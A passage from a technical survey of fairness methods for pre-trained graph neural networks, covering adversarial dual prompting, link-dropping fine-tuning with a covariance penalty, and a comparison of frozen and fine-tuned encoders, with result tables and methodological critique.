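An adapter works only on the encoder's final vector. Prompting also keeps the encoder's weights fixed, but it trains small additions to the data passing through the encoder. Adaptive Dual Prompting (ADPrompt), from *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (Yang, Fu and Li, 2025), trains these additions against a discriminator, using the adversarial game from the earlier sections.

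ADPrompt has two kinds of prompt. The first multiplies every input column by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the person's own features:

x̃ = m ⊙ x, with m = σ( ReLU(x U₁) U₂ )

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and U₁ and U₂ are trainable matrices. A column that reveals the attribute can get a low multiplier for one person and a higher one for another.

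The second kind corrects the messages. When node i collects the vector of its neighbour j at a layer, it receives hⱼ + eᵢⱼ instead of hⱼ. Another small network computes the correction eᵢⱼ from the current vectors of both nodes. All the links stay in the graph, but a correction close to −hⱼ would nearly cancel j's message.

A linear discriminator then predicts s from the final representation. The objective is the usual one, with λ in place of β, but only the prompts and the classifier train against the discriminator. The discriminator trains on the sensitive attributes of all nodes, so the method as described does not handle missing attributes. Like FairGNN's linear discriminator, this one can also miss information about s that is encoded nonlinearly.

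Yang and colleagues tested ADPrompt with four pre-training methods on four graphs, in a 50-shot setting (normally 50 labelled nodes per class). These results are for an encoder pre-trained with GraphCL, which trains it to match altered copies of the same graph. GPF+ is a prompting method without a fairness term. FPrompt adds one fixed prompt that represents the sensitive groups and a trainable one for the task.

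| Graph | Accuracy, GPF+ | Accuracy, FPrompt | Accuracy, ADPrompt | ΔSP, GPF+ | ΔSP, FPrompt | ΔSP, ADPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 58.43 | 54.83 | 59.86 | 2.54 | 3.93 | 1.54 |
| German | 56.83 | 58.67 | 65.50 | 5.07 | 3.73 | 2.62 |
| Pokec-n | 72.85 | 72.55 | 76.05 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 0.58 |
| Pokec-z | 74.24 | 70.37 | 70.33 | 2.17 | 4.21 | 1.04 |

ADPrompt had the smallest ΔSP of the eight methods in thirteen of the sixteen settings and tied for the smallest in one. The figures are averages of three runs, reported without spreads, so it is unclear how many of the narrower wins are real. If the test nodes have the usual label proportions, always predicting the positive label would be more accurate than every method on Credit and German, so the Pokec results are the useful ones.

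Yang and colleagues also compare ADPrompt with a classifier trained on the frozen encoder without prompts. That comparison is unreliable because the classifier's sixteen accuracies are the same to two decimals in the 10-shot and 50-shot results. Training on five times as many labels should have changed at least some of them, so one set of figures was probably copied.

Their ablation removed each kind of prompt in turn and showed that both help accuracy and fairness. It did not remove the discriminator, so the discriminator's own contribution is unknown. The "adversarial learning" baseline does not measure that contribution either, because the appendix describes it as training against perturbed features or links, which is closer to what GraphPAR means by "adversarial".

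ADPrompt's theorems do not provide a certificate. The fairness theorem bounds the difference between the groups' mean representations layer by layer, but it assumes that the prompts reduce the amplification at each layer, which is the effect that needs to be proved. Another theorem is that the prompts can reproduce the encoder's output for any altered version of the graph. This can't be right, because two people with identical features and surroundings always get identical prompts, while altering the graph could give them different encoder outputs.

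### Fine-tuning with a penalty and fewer links

Fairness fine-tuning can change the encoder's weights without a discriminator. *Drop Edges and Adapt* (Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane, 2023) takes a network already trained to predict links and fine-tunes it for another 100 epochs under a fairness penalty. A small second network scores every existing link from the vectors of the two nodes it connects, and the encoder drops the links with low scores. Fine-tuning updates both networks together, because dropping links changes the encoder's input so much that its weights need to adapt.

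The penalty is a covariance, as in FairGNN, but it applies to pairs of nodes. Let e be 1 for a link between members of the same group and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ be the predicted probability of the link. The penalty is the absolute covariance between e and ŷ, which is zero when links within groups and links between groups get the same average prediction. A second version of the penalty treats each group separately.

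Spinelli and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time on CiteSeer, where the sensitive attribute is a paper's category. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the predicted link rates for same-group and mixed pairs.

| Version | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with link removal and penalty | 88.4 | 25.3 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty only | 87.8 | 30.9 |
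| Fine-tuning with link removal only | 88.0 | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuning with neither | 88.6 | 45.2 |
| The method trained from scratch | 88.2 | 45.5 |

The method narrowed the gap when it started from a trained network but not when it trained from scratch. Spinelli and colleagues do not explain why, and the result comes from one graph. It is still useful evidence against the worry about degradation, because further training on the task made the network much fairer with almost no loss in AUC.

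The method did not reduce the gap on every graph. With a GCN and the same penalty, the gap fell from 38.2 to 23.7 points on a network of co-authors, but it rose slightly on PubMed (43.9 to 45.0) and on a Facebook graph that had almost no gap already (0.7 to 1.6). All the tests concern link prediction, and the initial training task also used links, so the experiment is closer to continued training than to pre-training without labels and then fine-tuning on node labels.

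### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders compared

An adapter takes little compute to train because the encoder runs once and all later training uses the stored vectors. Prompts also train few parameters, but they act before or inside the encoder, so each training step repeats the message passing. ADPrompt took about 30 seconds to train on Pokec-n and 6 seconds on Credit. Fine-tuning repeats the message passing and also updates all the encoder's weights.

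Freezing the encoder could reduce accuracy, since an adapter can't restore information that pre-training discarded. In GraphPAR's experiments, any loss was small. Before any fairness correction, classifiers on the three frozen encoders ranged from 2.3 points less accurate than a GCN trained on the labels to 7.5 points more accurate.

A frozen encoder is easier to reuse because a second team can train an adapter for its own attribute without changing the first team's model. This advantage is limited, however, because each new adapter needs data on people whose value for that attribute is known. GraphPAR's tests also use only one attribute at a time. The GraphPAR paper suggests handling several attributes by shifting representations along several directions, but does not test this.

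Work on images gives some evidence that a corrected space can serve a second task. *FairSplit* (2026) trained a small projection on three frozen image encoders to predict high cheekbones without depending on gender. A new linear classifier on the corrected vectors then predicted age, without using gender labels. This classifier improved every fairness measure with all three encoders and kept at least 95 per cent of the average precision of ordinary training.

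The frozen encoder remains the weak point for privacy, because anyone who obtains its output h can train a probe to recover the sensitive attribute, whatever adapter the bank uses. GraphPAR's attribute classifier was most accurate on the unshifted vectors. Fine-tuning the encoder against an effective discriminator would at least reduce the leakage in h itself. The adapter's output should reveal less than h, but the GraphPAR paper reports no probe trained on it. If the adapter only equalised the group means, a linear probe would do no better than chance, but a non-linear one might still succeed, as one did on the edited X-ray vectors.

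An adapter trained only for the task offers no protection. *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (2024) trained adapters on BERT, a language model, and on a version already corrected for gender bias. On one dataset, a set of biographies, probes still recovered gender to a great extent. On the other, the corrected version leaked more than the original.

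The two approaches also offer different guarantees. A bank can use GraphPAR to identify which customers' predictions would not change under a given shift, and this holds as long as the adapter and classifier stay the same. In theory, training against a discriminator guarantees parity between whole groups, but only at equilibrium.

None of these papers compares correcting a frozen encoder with fully fine-tuning the same pre-trained encoder. GraphPAR's baselines (FairGNN, NIFTY and EDITS) do not start from its pre-trained encoders, so its comparison mixes the effect of pre-training with that of the correction. On Credit, the DGI encoder had a ΔSP of 7.87 before any correction, already below the 9.20 of the FairGNN re-run. Yang and colleagues include no fully fine-tuned encoder, and Hu and colleagues include no frozen one. FairSplit comes closest because it was tested with both frozen and fine-tuned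 networks. Fine-tuning an image network with it cut the parity gap from 23.0 to 9.5 points and kept 97 per cent of the average precision, but the frozen tests used a different network and different data.

The missing experiment would start every run from the same pre-trained weights and use the same labels and known attributes. Some runs would train an adapter, either with worst-case shifts or against a discriminator, and others would fine-tune the whole encoder against the same discriminator. The experiment would run each method at several fairness weights, to compare full curves of accuracy against ΔSP, and train a new probe on the vectors the bank would release from each.
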